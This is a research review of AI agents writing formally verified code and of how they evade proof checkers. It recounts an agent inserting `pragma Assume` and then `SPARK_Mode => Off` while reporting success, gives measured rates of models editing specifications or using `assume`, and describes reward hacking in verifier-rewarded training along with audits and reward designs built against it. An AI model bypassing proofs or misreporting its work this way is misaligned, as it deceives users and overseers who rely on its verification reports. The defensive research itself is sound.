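An agent that can't complete a proof can keep trying, report that it has failed, or change something so that the verifier accepts the file anyway. Researchers knew about the last option by 2024, when Loughridge and colleagues barred `assume false` and `{:verify false}` from DafnyBench. Bursuc and colleagues put the best result at the time at 68%, with Claude 3 Opus, so models often failed to finish a proof. Agents have since begun to write whole verified systems, and several groups have described what happened when a proof failed.

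### Security software in SPARK

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, July 2026) gives the fullest account. AI agents wrote a collection of security software in SPARK, including encryption, key exchange methods meant to withstand quantum computers, and a client for the Matrix chat network. GNATprove discharged 49,280 proof obligations, 5,039 of them for a hash map that a person had written. Apart from the hash map, a human supervisor set the direction and reviewed the results but wrote no code, contracts or proofs. The agent was first GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex and later Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's Claude Code.

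The agent wrote tests, contracts, code and proof annotations, then ran the compiler, the tests and GNATprove. If GNATprove couldn't prove a check, the agent had instructions to look for the cause, such as a bug, a missing contract or a weak loop invariant. It was also instructed to try simple repairs, like a tighter type or a more precise precondition, before giving the solver more time.

In the first attempt at ML-KEM, a standardized post-quantum method for agreeing on a secret key, the agent could not prove some of the obligations. To get past them, it added `pragma Assume` statements, which GNATprove accepts without proof, and reported success. A person found the problem by reviewing the code. Philipp doesn't say how many assumptions there were or which of the two models added them.

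The agent's instructions now forbid using `pragma Assume` to silence an obligation that fails because of weak code or contracts. The agent stopped doing that, but it then marked code in many places as `SPARK_Mode => Off`. This can remove more from the proof than an assumption, which adds a single premise, because it turns off every check in a body, including those GNATprove could have proved.

An automatic ban on `SPARK_Mode => Off` would have rejected good code too. The software reads random numbers from the operating system and sends data through network sockets. GNATprove cannot analyse either, so the project puts these parts in separate packages with SPARK switched off. Searching for the setting would not show whether the agent used it for a socket or for a failed proof, so Philipp relies on the written instructions and human review.

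The check for added constructs would not have settled the matter either, because the agent wrote these files from scratch and there was no original to compare them with. But part of the review could be automated, because the project keeps its unprovable code in separate packages. A checker could reject `SPARK_Mode => Off` everywhere except in a short list of those packages, and a person would then have to review only additions to the list.

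### Wrong code that passed every proof

The same project produced a fault of another kind in its code for SSH, the protocol for secure remote logins. The two sides of an SSH connection derive their encryption keys by hashing four values: a shared secret K, a hash H of the key exchange, a letter X that identifies the key, and a session identifier. The standard requires

HASH(K ‖ H ‖ X ‖ session_id),

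where ‖ joins values end to end. The agent wrote

HASH(K ‖ X ‖ H ‖ session_id).

GNATprove proved all 1,190 obligations for the SSH code, which ruled out run-time errors such as overflows and invalid array indices. The code hashed two inputs in the wrong order, which causes no such error. The opening handshake with OpenSSH, an independent implementation, also appeared to work, because the key exchange and the server's signature depend only on the exchange hash H. The mistake showed when the first encrypted packet decrypted incorrectly.

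No contract stated the formula, so the agent had no proof obligation to fail or evade. A routine in FrodoKEM, another post-quantum method, had a similar fault. It packed two bits into each coefficient, which is correct only for the smallest parameter set. The code passed every proof and the official test vectors for that set, and only the vectors for larger sets exposed the error.

Searching for escape hatches finds neither of these faults. Tests may also miss an assumption like the ones in ML-KEM, because the code it covers may happen to be correct. A project therefore has to look for escape hatches and for faults like these separately.

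### Measured rates in Verus

Philipp gives no rate of bypasses, but Yang, Neamtu and colleagues (2025) give one in *VeruSAGE*. They tested language models on 849 proof tasks from eight verified Rust systems, including an operating system and a storage system. The average task file has 947 lines, compared with 32 in VerusBench, the set of 150 small programs used to test AutoVerus.

In one setting, a general-purpose coding agent received a short prompt, the Verus verifier, its standard library and a cheating checker. The prompt forbade `assume`, `admit`, new axioms, unproved lemmas and any change to the contracts or the executable code. It also told the agent to run the checker before finishing and repair any illegal changes the checker reported. The table shows how often three models cheated without the checker, but the success rates and times come from runs with it.

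| Model | Tasks solved | Average time per task | Cheated without the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 3.7 minutes | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 9.2 minutes | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 7.2 minutes | 7% |

For Sonnet 4, 14% is about 119 tasks. The models assumed the property they had to prove, marked whole functions as trusted, or changed preconditions and postconditions to make the proof easier. With the checker, the rate fell below 1.5% for every model. In most of the remaining cases, the model could not find a proof and used an assumption or axiom in place of the missing part.

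The fall doesn't show exactly what the checker contributed. Yang and colleagues don't say whether the prohibitions stayed in the prompt when they removed the checker. In a related comparison, they removed both the checker and the standard library, and all three models proved fewer tasks. With the checker in place, some of the models that would have cheated may therefore have kept working and found a real proof.

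In a study published in October 2026, Strelbytska and colleagues gave eleven models three independent attempts at each VerusBench task, with up to ten verifier runs per attempt. They then examined the tasks that a model had failed on all three attempts. In some of these attempts, Verus had accepted the final file, but a later check rejected it because the model had edited the task's code or specification.

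| Model | VerusBench tasks solved | Attempts at unsolved tasks | Of these, rejected for a forbidden edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.3% | 3 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.7% | 6 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 97.3% | 12 | 0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 95.3% | 21 | 24% |
| GLM-5.2 | 88.7% | 51 | 14% |
| Grok 4.3 | 86.0% | 63 | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 85.3% | 66 | 27% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 80.7% | 87 | 6% |
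| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.7% | 114 | 10% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 29.3% | 318 | 2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 28.0% | 324 | 1% |

The last column gives percentages of the failed attempts analyzed, not of all attempts, so they aren't cheating rates. For GPT-5.6 Terra, 27% of 66 attempts is 18, or 4% of the 450 it made in total. The true number may be higher, because the analysis leaves out failed attempts at tasks that the model solved on another try. But some of the 18 may be careless edits, since the models had to return the whole file.

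The two weakest models rarely produced a file that Verus accepted, even with an altered task, because most of their attempts ended in syntax errors.

Forbidden edits were much rarer on the TLA+ tasks, where they ended at most 1% of the failed attempts. The models could write only in a fixed slot on these tasks, so the low rate is not evidence that they were more honest.

### What the vericoding benchmark forbids

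In the benchmark Bursuc and colleagues released in September 2025, a model receives a specification and must write both the code and its proof. The prompts forbid `assume` and `{:axiom}` in Dafny, `assume` and `unimplemented!()` in Verus, and `sorry`, `admit`, `axiom` and several unsafe constructs in Lean. The Lean prompt does allow a model to use `sorry` in early rounds to get useful error messages, but not in its final answer.

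The model fills marked gaps in a file, so it can't rewrite the specification directly. A script searches the model's answer for forbidden constructs, and the verifier then checks the completed file. If either check fails, the model receives the error messages and tries again, usually with a limit of five attempts in total. Bursuc and colleagues also anticipated that a model might open a comment in one gap and close it in the next to comment out the specification between them, but no model did this.

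The benchmark paper doesn't report how often the script rejected an answer, so it gives no rate of attempted cheating. A manual inspection of at most 125 successful answers found no cheating that the script had missed. If 1% of all successful answers had contained an undetected bypass, a random sample of that size would still have had more than a 25% chance of including none of them.

At least one of the tested models solved 82% of the Dafny tasks, 44% of the Verus tasks and 27% of the Lean tasks. On the older DafnyBench, where the code already exists, Claude Opus 4.1 reached 89%.

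### Accounts from F*

For F*, the evidence comes from experience reports. Ioannidis, Swamy and colleagues (2026) call their evidence in *Proofs Promptly* anecdotal, so it cannot be used to estimate a rate. Their agents wrote verified data structures, translated unverified code into a formal language and moved existing proofs to new frameworks. Three experts spent two weeks on work that Ioannidis and colleagues estimate would have taken about half a year by hand. The experts described each problem in ordinary language, reviewed the specifications the agents generated, and occasionally supplied an important invariant.

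*Formalizing Data Structures and Algorithms with Agents* (Swamy, 2026) describes a larger project based on a standard algorithms textbook. Claude Opus 4.6 produced more than 100,000 lines of F* for about 50 algorithms, and Swamy wrote none of them. The main difficulty was the quality of the specifications, which came to roughly 5,000 lines. Kruskal's algorithm, for example, should connect all the points of a network using connections with the smallest total weight. The project's catalogue, which an AI review produced, describes the algorithm's specification only as requiring the result to be a forest, meaning that it contains no loops. An empty set of connections would also satisfy that description.

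### Open and concealed placeholders

An agent may leave an assumption unproved without trying to deceive anyone. A placeholder is open if the agent tells the user about it, and concealed if the agent presents the proof as complete. The ML-KEM assumptions were concealed in this sense because the agent had reported success, even though they were visible in the source.

Open placeholders are a normal part of writing proofs. In Atmosphere, an operating system whose verification was still in progress, Yang and colleagues found 17 functions with long, incomplete proofs that contained one or two `assume` statements. Sonnet 4.5 completed 16 of them when it started from the partial proofs, but only six when it started from nothing. An agent that deletes its partial work to comply with a ban on `assume` may therefore lose work that would help complete the proof.

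The 14%, 7% and 2% that Yang and colleagues measured combine openly marked gaps with concealed ones. Their rules allowed no assumptions, so even an agent that openly marked a gap would have counted as cheating. Separating the two would require comparing each file with what the agent told the user about it. None of the studies described here publishes a rate of concealed placeholders. Rates from general coding tests are no substitute, because those tests measure different behaviour, such as writing code that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected answers.

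An agent could also hide an assumption in the source itself by renaming `admit` or putting `assume` in a macro. Strelbytska and colleagues check for both tricks but don't report that a model used either.

Letting the agent stop without a proof is one way to encourage openness. In TLA-Verus, the prover may declare that a property is false, and the reviewer then examines the claim. An agent can misuse this option, as the mistaken disproof of Agreement showed, but a person or another agent can check an explicit claim.

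### Impossible goals and lack of ability

An agent cannot honestly prove a false statement. One unfinished lemma in Atmosphere stated that the first element of a non-empty sequence never appears again later in the sequence. After several failed proofs, Sonnet 4.5 found the counterexample [1, 1] and proposed adding the condition that the sequence has no duplicates. Human experts confirmed this correction and four others in the same file.

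That edit was the right response here because people who knew what the lemma was for could review it, but a benchmark that compares specifications would have rejected it as cheating.

But false goals explain very little of the measured cheating. Every task in the main VeruSAGE benchmark comes from a function that people had already verified, so each had a proof. On VerusBench, Opus 5 solved 149 of the 150 tasks, so at least 21 of the 22 that GPT-5.6 Terra failed had a proof. In the SPARK project, GNATprove eventually showed that the finished ML-KEM code has no run-time errors. One ML-KEM lemma was too hard for the automatic solvers, but the agent proved it in the proof assistant Isabelle.

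Lack of ability explains more of the cheating, because models cheated mainly on proofs they couldn't find, and there are now fewer of these. F*'s *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming* dates the change to late 2025, when models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 made it largely possible to write proofs automatically. By October 2026, Opus 5 could solve nearly all of VerusBench, and both Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro solved all 40 of the much longer TLA+ tasks. The best models rarely need a bypass for problems of this size.

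But a model's failure rate alone doesn't determine how often it cheats when it can't find a proof. GPT-5 failed more VeruSAGE tasks than Sonnet 4, but it cheated far less and gave up sooner. Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.6 Terra solved nearly the same share of VerusBench, yet forbidden edits ended 5% of Grok's attempts at unsolved tasks and 27% of Terra's.

### Weak feedback, habits and the passing check

Philipp blames weak feedback and concludes that an agent can be trusted only as far as its checks can distinguish success from failure. The VeruSAGE results support this, since cheating became rare once the agents could run a checker. In the VerusBench experiment, by contrast, the models received only Verus's error messages. The check for forbidden edits ran after Verus had accepted the file and the attempt had ended, so the model received no feedback that its edit had disqualified it.

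Swamy saw feedback change the agent's behavior in a case that did not involve cheating. At first, the F* tools did not check whether loops in this kind of program terminate. After a colleague added the check and wrote a few examples, the agent supplied termination measures for nearly all the loops in the project.

Feedback explains why a bypass succeeds, but models may try one in the first place because they imitate human code, in which `assume` often marks unfinished work. The benchmarks also contain such constructs. To keep the VeruSAGE files short, Yang and colleagues removed the bodies of all helper functions and marked them `external_body`, which the prompt prohibited the model from adding. Many of the vericoding tasks have `assume {:axiom} false` where the code should go. A model that has seen many such files may use a placeholder without intending to deceive the user.

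Imitation may explain the partial proofs that remained in VeruSAGE after the checker was introduced. It is a weaker explanation when a model changes a postcondition, because that leaves no visible gap for someone to fill later. It doesn't explain the false report about ML-KEM.

Philipp explains this behaviour by saying that an agent optimizes for the check it is given, and weakens that check if doing so is easier than improving the code. This would account for the altered contracts, and for the switch from `pragma Assume` to `SPARK_Mode => Off` after the first was blocked. The evidence is indirect, because none of these studies varied how the models were trained. A model that imitates human placeholders and a model that has learned to satisfy the verifier may both write `assume` where a proof fails. To tell them apart, researchers have to change what the model is rewarded for and see whether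 its behaviour changes too.

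## Training models when the verifier gives the reward

If a model adds an `assume` to a single proof, only that file is worthless, and a checker that finds the statement can discard it. In training, the same statement can affect every proof the model writes afterwards, because reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. If the reward is the verifier's verdict, `assume false` earns as much as a real proof. Earning a reward without accomplishing the intended task is called reward hacking.

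A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), shows how strong the effect can be. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and an attempt with reward rᵢ gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r),

where mean(r) and std(r) are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a proof it cannot find. Seven fail honestly and get 0, and one contains `assume false` and gets 1. The cheating attempt then has an advantage of about 2.6, and each honest one about −0.4. On an easier task where four of the eight attempts succeed honestly, each success has an advantage of only 1. Hard tasks, on which models are most tempted to cheat, therefore also give a lone shortcut the strongest push.

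### A shortcut that spread through examples

A shortcut can spread even if nobody changes the model's weights. *AlphaVerus* (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, 2024) uses the language model Llama 3.1 70B to translate Dafny programs into Verus. The system starts with a few examples of verified code, adds successful translations to a pool, and draws the examples for later prompts from that pool, so the model learns from its own earlier work.

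Aggarwal and colleagues ran this loop on 100 programs with Verus as the only filter. At first, the model used `assume(false)` in a single program. Later prompts could include that program as an example, and soon the model used the statement in every translation. After a rule blocked it, the model used other shortcuts, including trivial specifications and a debugging feature that permits infinite loops.

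The full system therefore filters translations in three ways:

- A rule-based detector searches the text for `assume(false)`, the attribute `external` and trivial preconditions.
- A language model compares each translation with the Dafny original several times, and the system rejects the translation if enough of these comparisons find a mismatch.
- Another prompt asks the model to satisfy the translated specification with a trivial program, such as one that returns an empty array. If Verus accepts that program, the system discards the translation.

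With these filters, the system produced 247 translations, but some still had empty specifications. When Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) set out to reuse the data as a benchmark in *EXVERUS*, they found many tasks whose preconditions and postconditions were always true. They had a language model judge each program five times, with slightly different prompts, and kept the 67 tasks that passed a majority vote. A detector can search for escape hatches from a list of their names, but no such list exists for weak specifications.

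### Partial credit for partial proofs

In AlphaVerus, the model wrote both the specifications and the programs, and its weights did not change. Ma and colleagues gave the model a fixed specification and updated its weights. They trained Qwen models with 1.7 to 35 billion parameters on DafnyBench and on SWE-Proof, which contains verified Python models of repairs to real software projects. In code generation, the harder task, the model writes both the code and its proof. In annotation repair, it receives correct code and writes only the proof annotations.

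An episode is one attempt at a task, with up to 20 turns. The model can run the verifier, run the program, request an audit, or submit its work. The audit compares specifications and checks for added constructs.

The reward also had to solve a problem unrelated to cheating. If every attempt in a group fails, a pass-or-fail reward gives them all 0, and the model learns nothing from the task. Ma and colleagues therefore use the verifier's error messages to give partial credit. They sort proof obligations into five categories: postconditions, preconditions, safety checks such as array bounds, loop invariants, and termination. For each category c, let N_c be the number of obligations that the task requires and e_c the number of failures that the verifier reports. The share that the submission proves is

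r_c = max(0, N_c − e_c) / N_c,

and the obligation ratio is the weighted average

Ω = Σ w_c r_c / Σ w_c,

taken over the categories that occur in the task. For code generation, the weight w_c is 1.0 for postconditions, 0.5 for preconditions and safety checks, and 0.25 for loop invariants and termination. A program that doesn't compile gets a ratio of 0.

Suppose a task has three postconditions and some safety checks. A submission passes all the safety checks but fails one postcondition, so

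Ω = (1.0 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 1) / (1.0 + 0.5) ≈ 0.78.

A program that avoids crashing but fails all three postconditions would get a ratio of 0.33. With equal weights the ratio would be 0.5, which is a lot of credit for such a program.

The environment takes the counts N_c from the task and fixes them before the episode begins. Otherwise, a model could raise its ratio by adding obligations that are easy to prove, such as the loop invariant `true`.

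Annotation repair also uses hidden probes, which are annotations from a reference proof that the model never sees. The environment inserts each probe into the submission and tests whether the model's own annotations are strong enough to prove it. Inserting a probe as another loop invariant would spoil the test, because the verifier assumes invariants at the start of each pass, so the probe would help prove itself. When Ma and colleagues inserted probes as invariants in programs with only vacuous invariants, most of the probes passed. When they used isolated assertions instead, the pass rate was about a third as high.

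### What each kind of submission earns

The score of a submission is

s = Ω − C − 3P + 2V.

C is 1 if the audit finds a change to the specification or another protected part of the task, and P is 1 if it finds a new escape hatch. V is 1 if the verifier accepts the program and the audit finds neither fault. Otherwise, each of these is 0. For the example with three postconditions, the possible scores are:

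| What the model does | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Proves everything honestly | 1 + 2 | 3 |
| Submits the honest partial proof | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Deletes the failing postcondition, so that the rest verifies | 1 − 1 | 0 |
| Submits nothing | Fixed penalty | −1.5 |
| Assumes the failing postcondition, so that everything verifies | 1 − 3 | −2 |

The bonus of 2 separates a complete proof from a nearly complete one. An honest attempt never scores below 0 and submitting nothing carries a penalty, so a stuck model does best to submit what it has. The penalty is needed because most early attempts score close to 0. Without it, models submitted less and less often during the first twenty training steps.

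An assumed proof scores lower than submitting no proof, so a model that can't find a real proof gains nothing by cheating. In the group of eight attempts, suppose the seven honest failures now score 0.5 each and the assumed proof scores −2. The assumed proof's advantage changes from about 2.6 to about −2.6, so training makes it less likely.

The scores separate honest from dishonest work less clearly when the model alters the specification. A program with a weakened specification can score as high as 0, the same as an honest program that doesn't compile. It often scores lower, because it may also lose part of its ratio. In one episode, the model submitted a nearly empty program that Dafny accepted, but its ratio was 0.4 and its score was −0.6.

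That episode still ended with the full reward of 3, because the model's next submission was a genuine proof and an episode keeps its best score. If a better submission follows, a rejected shortcut uses up a turn but doesn't reduce the reward. This lets a model recover from a mistake, but it also lets the model find out what the audit rejects with little penalty.

Large penalties can also distort learning. Ma and colleagues tried a different training method, in which the advantage depends on a learned component's prediction of the reward. The training reward rose, but the model verified fewer held-out programs. The component had learned to predict the penalties, which are easy to recognize from a program's surface features, rather than how much of the proof was complete. GRPO avoids this by comparing attempts at the same task directly.

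### Results on held-out programs

Ma and colleagues counted a held-out task as solved only if both the verifier and the audit accepted the final program. The table shows the results for the 35-billion-parameter model on DafnyBench:

| Training | Annotation repair | Code generation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 66.1% |
| Imitating reference solutions | 60.9% | 53.2% |
| Pass-or-fail reward | 75.2% | 71.0% |
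| Obligation ratio with penalties and bonus | 76.7% | 93.5% |

The code generation results cover 124 tasks, so the last two rows correspond to 88 and 116 solved tasks. Each trained model's result comes from the checkpoint that did best on these same tasks, so these results are probably all slightly too high. In both reinforcement learning runs for code generation, a second model, trained only on annotation repair, could rewrite the proof annotations in a submission. Without it, the model trained with the graded reward solved 88.7% of the tasks.

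The difference between 71.0% and 93.5% shows the value of a graded score, not the effect of the audit, because the pass-or-fail reward also rewarded only sound proofs. An assumed proof scored 0, the same as an attempt that failed verification. To measure the audit's effect, researchers would have to train another model on the verifier's verdict alone and count the escape hatches in its programs. None of the runs in the table did this.

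On DafnyBench, between 10% and 45% of submissions failed the audit at first, depending on model size. The failure rate fell during training in every run, and for the largest model it ended near zero. On SWE-Proof code generation, it ended at 0.4%.

The initial rates include careless edits as well as cheating, because the audit rejects both. In the episode with the nearly empty program, for example, the model's first submission failed because it had rewritten a `for` loop as a `while` loop, and the altered program didn't verify. Part of the decline therefore comes from the models learning to return the task unchanged.

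### An episode with an impossible contract

One DafnyBench task requires a method that no one can write. Given natural numbers x and y with y − x > 2, the method must return a natural number z with x < z² < y. For x = 4 and y = 8, z² would have to be 5, 6 or 7, none of which is a square. A second method must prove that 1 equals 2, which it can do by calling the first with these values. The task comes from an exercise on how contradictory contracts make false statements provable.

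The 35-billion-parameter model attempted this task in an evaluation early in its training. It worked out that no suitable z exists and wrote `assume false` in the body, with a comment acknowledging the limitation. Dafny accepted the program. The audit found the assumption and also a missing method signature, so both penalties applied and the score was 1 − 1 − 3 = −3. A reward based on the verifier alone would have been the full 3.

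The model's next turn contained 559 lines of reasoning. These included a recalled list of forbidden phrases, which had `assume false` but not `assume` alone, and the option of assuming the postcondition directly. They also included a caveat that assuming something untrue is generally unsound. The turn reached its length limit before the model submitted anything. Ma and colleagues describe the audit as covering all unchecked assumptions, so it should also catch an assumed postcondition.

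The comment in this episode openly explained the assumption, but the environment had no way to report that the contract was impossible. A model that explained the contradiction and submitted nothing would have received −1.5, while one that submitted a body it knew to be wrong could have earned partial credit. TLA-Verus and Vero avoid this problem by accepting a claim that the task is faulty.

### What a low rate of audit failures shows

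A model can stop failing an audit because it has stopped cheating, or because it now cheats in ways that the audit doesn't cover. The added-construct check can miss this second kind of cheating because, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge, it is only as strong as its list of constructs for the language in use. If the list omitted a construct, a proof that used it would score 3 and count as a success. Training would then make that construct more common while the failure rate stayed near zero.

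Some of the evidence for real progress doesn't depend on the audit. In a further experiment on SWE-Proof, the model also had to repair the software project itself, and the repair was checked with the project's own tests, which the model never saw. The share of issues it resolved rose from 59.6% to 72.5%. However, these tests ran on the repaired project, not on the verified model of it, so they would not have exposed an assumption in the proof.

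Even a complete audit can miss reward hacking if the original specification is weak. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 618 Dafny tasks derived from programming problems. A program received a reward of 1 if it verified, kept its preconditions and postconditions, and contained no escape hatch such as `assume false` or `{:verify false}`. It received 0.1 if it compiled and met the other conditions but didn't verify. On held-out tasks, the average reward rose from 0.022 to 0.581.

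Tan looked at the programs behind these numbers for five held-out tasks whose outputs the system had recorded throughout training. The successful programs were often very short. In one task, the postcondition required only that the result not be negative, and the model returned 0. In another, the specification contained a function that calculated the area of farmland left after building roads, and the model called that function.

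Both programs would pass an audit, but the first is wrong for most inputs. The second returns the right area for every input, so a user could rely on it. It is a problem only for training, because the model gets the full reward without having to work out an algorithm.

To remove such tasks, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate the Dafny tasks in the vericoding benchmark for difficulty, for how faithfully the specification expressed the problem, and for how much of the solution it gave away. This filtering left 1,149 of the 2,334 tasks. In a new run on these, the held-out reward peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. The remaining tasks were also harder and the output format was different, so the gap between 0.581 and 0.247 does not measure how much of the first reward came from hacking. In a later experiment, the model could read the verifier's errors and try up to four times, and its success rate on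 the filtered tasks rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

The audit by Ma and colleagues also does not correct weak specifications, because its purpose is to keep specifications unchanged. DafnyBench contains at least one faulty task, the one with the impossible contract. If a task's contract permitted a trivial answer, that answer would raise the verified rate and still pass the audit.

### Measuring a verifier's errors before training

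Researchers rarely know the true quality of every output, so it is hard to tell how far a reward has diverged from it. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) uses a setting where true quality can be calculated. Its models explain the decisions of access rules instead of writing proofs. The rules allow or block an action depending on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool involved. There are only 124,416 combinations of feature values, so a program can determine exactly which features were responsible for each decision.

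Arunkumar and colleagues trained models with 4 billion parameters on deliberately flawed versions of a reward for explaining decisions. They also calculated the true reward, which is high if an explanation cites all the features that mattered and no others. One flawed version checked only whether the cited features were sufficient to determine the decision. Citing extra features never reduces that score, so the model trained on it padded its explanations. In one late example, it cited eight features where three were enough. The model's flawed reward reached 0.940 while its true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Models trained on the true reward reached 0.871 on average.

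Another version checked only whether the explanation named the right decision. Nearly every attempt did, so the rewards within a group were equal and the model learned nothing in 137 of 150 training steps. Random errors in the reward slowed learning, but errors that mostly preserved the ranking of explanations did no harm.

Arunkumar and colleagues could largely predict these outcomes before training from two measurements on prepared explanations of known quality. The first, selection error, is the probability that a verifier scores the worse of two explanations higher, with a tie counting as half. It was 0.208 for the sufficiency check and 0.504, no better than chance, for the check of the decision alone. The second is whether the verifier's scores are too high or too low on average. At the same selection error, verifiers that scored too high, which the paper calls optimistic, did more damage.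 Predicting when a model would stop learning from a reward also required a short trial run. In ten repetitions with other models and settings, training with the sufficiency check always gave a lower true reward than exact training, but the size of the loss varied for unknown reasons.

A verifier that accepts `assume false` is optimistic in this sense. If the reward is the verdict alone, a proof that uses `assume false` gets 1 and an honest partial proof gets 0, so the worse submission always scores higher. When the score includes the audit, the assumed proof gets −2 and the partial proof at least 0, which corrects the ranking for every escape hatch on the list. A proof that uses an escape hatch missing from the list gets 3, so it again always scores higher than the honest partial proof.

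The padding result comes from small models and a task where a model can cheat gradually, by adding one feature at a time. An escape hatch works all at once, and a model has to write one before training can reward it. Models that imitate human placeholders will probably write one eventually. Developers could measure a program verifier's selection error in the same way, using a prepared set of honest proofs, partial proofs and known shortcuts. But nobody can list every program a model might write, so the test would cover only the shortcuts its designers had thought of.

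## What still has to be trusted after the checks pass

Suppose a model delivers a Dafny program that verifies. Specification comparison finds no change, the audit finds no new escape hatch, and smoke tests find no contradiction. The program can still misbehave if the verifier or its solver accepted a false proof, the compiler translated the program wrongly, foreign code breaks its contract, or the specification describes the wrong behavior. Researchers have found faults of all four kinds.

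### The verifier and the solver

Testing a verifier requires programs whose correct verdict is already known. *Testing Dafny (Experience Paper)* (Irfan, Porncharoenwase and colleagues, 2022) presents XDsmith, which randomly generates such programs for Dafny. They contain no loops or recursion, and their main method takes no input, so each has exactly one execution. XDsmith runs the program, records the values that occur, and turns them into contracts and assertions. It can make an assertion true for that execution or deliberately false. Dafny has a soundness bug if it accepts a false assertion, and may have a precision bug if it rejects a true one. A precision bug annoys programmers but lets no wrong program through.

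XDsmith ran on 100 machines for three months. The project found 31 bugs, and Dafny's developers confirmed them all. Nineteen were in the compilers, eleven in the verifier, and one in the code that prints Dafny programs. Three of the verifier bugs concerned soundness. One let a program create an array without giving its length, and the resulting C# program didn't compile. Another let a program build a set of functions, although Dafny requires set elements to be comparable and functions are not.

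Two of the three turned up in the compiler tests, and a person noticed the third while describing Dafny's rules to XDsmith. None came from the deliberately false assertions. That is mildly reassuring, but the tests left out loops, recursion and quantified statements, which need the hardest reasoning.

In *Crash-free Deductive Verifiers*, Nauta, Gerhold and Huisman (2026) fed random programs to several verifiers. They found new bugs in two of them, VerCors and VeriFast, and none in Dafny. They were looking for crashes, so the results are little evidence about wrong verdicts.

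Solvers have had more serious faults. Christakis, Donaldson and colleagues, in *Testing Program Analyzers and Verifiers*, a report on a seminar in June 2025, describe a testing tool that found 25 new bugs in Z3 and two other solvers. Some were logical errors that had survived in released versions for years. Philipp gives a small example from November 2026 in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*. Z3 answered "unsatisfiable" to the conditions

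B ⊆ {0, 1, 2, 3}, 0 ∈ B, |B ∪ B| = 4,

although B = {0, 1, 2, 3} satisfies all three. A verifier that relied on this answer would accept a false proof. Verus never uses this part of Z3, so the bug cannot affect it.

The Verus version that Philipp used, from October 2026, has three known soundness bugs. Two let a self-contradictory type definition get past the check that should reject it. The third makes a tactic treat two different bit-shift expressions as equal. With any of these bugs, Verus can accept a false postcondition in a program that contains no escape hatch. A better solver wouldn't help, because the error happens when Verus translates the program, and the formula it then sends to Z3 really is unsatisfiable.

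Philipp's project does remove the solver from the trusted base. AI agents extended Z3 so that it writes a certificate for each "unsatisfiable" answer, and verified programs check the certificates. The project certified all 3,726 queries from 20 Verus packages. Certifying them and checking the last translation step took 22 minutes, compared with 23 for Verus itself, but for one package this took seven times as long as verification. The packages were the project's own checkers and small examples, and the certificate format covers what they needed, so it may not cover some queries from other Verus code.

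Certificates also need a reliable checker. The widely used checker drat-trim read the number −010 as −8 because of the leading zero, and accepted an invalid proof that a satisfiable formula was unsatisfiable. The solver Sundance ignored the commands that withdraw earlier assumptions, so it could issue a valid proof about a different problem from the one the user posed.

Researchers disagree about how much such bugs matter. In a debate at the 2025 seminar, John Regehr argued that testing verifiers is worthwhile, and Alastair Donaldson argued the opposite. In *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, Donaldson (2026) is still "not fully sold" on the dangers, despite having worked on such testing. The doubt is reasonable for code that people write, because an honest mistake passes only if it coincides with a bug in the verifier. Philipp points out that an agent rewarded for passing the verifier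 has a strong incentive to find such bugs. The danger is therefore greater for code from a model trained on the verifier's verdict, as the proofs that exploited Lean's `apply?` bug suggest.

### The compiler

Dafny proves facts about the source code, but the user runs a translation of it into C#, Java, Go or another language. One of XDsmith's test programs shows what can go wrong:

```dafny
method Main() {
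  var a := multiset{12}[12 := 0];
  var b := multiset{42};
  print 12 in a, " ", a == b, "\n";
}
```

A multiset is a set that counts repetitions. The first line sets the count of 12 to zero, which leaves `a` empty, so the program should print "false false". Only the Java version did. The C# version printed "true false", the Go version "false true", and the JavaScript version "true true". Most of the translations kept an entry for 12 with a count of zero and then treated it as present.

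Comparing translations reveals a bug only if their results differ. At one point, all of Dafny's compilers translated the superset test into a subset test, so every compiled version printed that {1} is a superset of {1, 2}. XDsmith found the error because the verifier, which had the right definition, rejected an assertion based on the printed result.

*Randomised Testing of the Compiler for a Verification-Aware Programming Language* (Donaldson, Sheth and colleagues, 2024) introduced two more tools, fuzz-d and DafnyFuzz, which also generate loops and other features missing from XDsmith's programs. The tools found 24 more compiler bugs, 18 of which Dafny's developers had confirmed. Nine of the bugs produced programs that ran but computed a wrong result or stopped with an error that the source code didn't allow. The others made the compiler crash or produce code that didn't compile, so a programmer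 would notice them.

Donaldson and colleagues consider compiler bugs that silently produce wrong code arguably worse than verifier bugs, because neither code review nor verification can reveal them. They call extensive testing the only practical defence at present. Verus programs go through the ordinary Rust compiler, which has far more users than Dafny's compilers but must also be trusted.

### Contracts on external code

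A contract on foreign code is an escape hatch that the designers chose, so the checks for added constructs let it through. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined what happens at this boundary. They studied IronFleet, written in Dafny, and Verdi and Chapar, written in Rocq. All three keep data on several servers that must stay consistent when machines or networks fail. Code review and testing exposed 16 bugs:

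| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi assumed that one read from the network returns a complete request |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out a duplicated request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool accepted any program if Z3 crashed |

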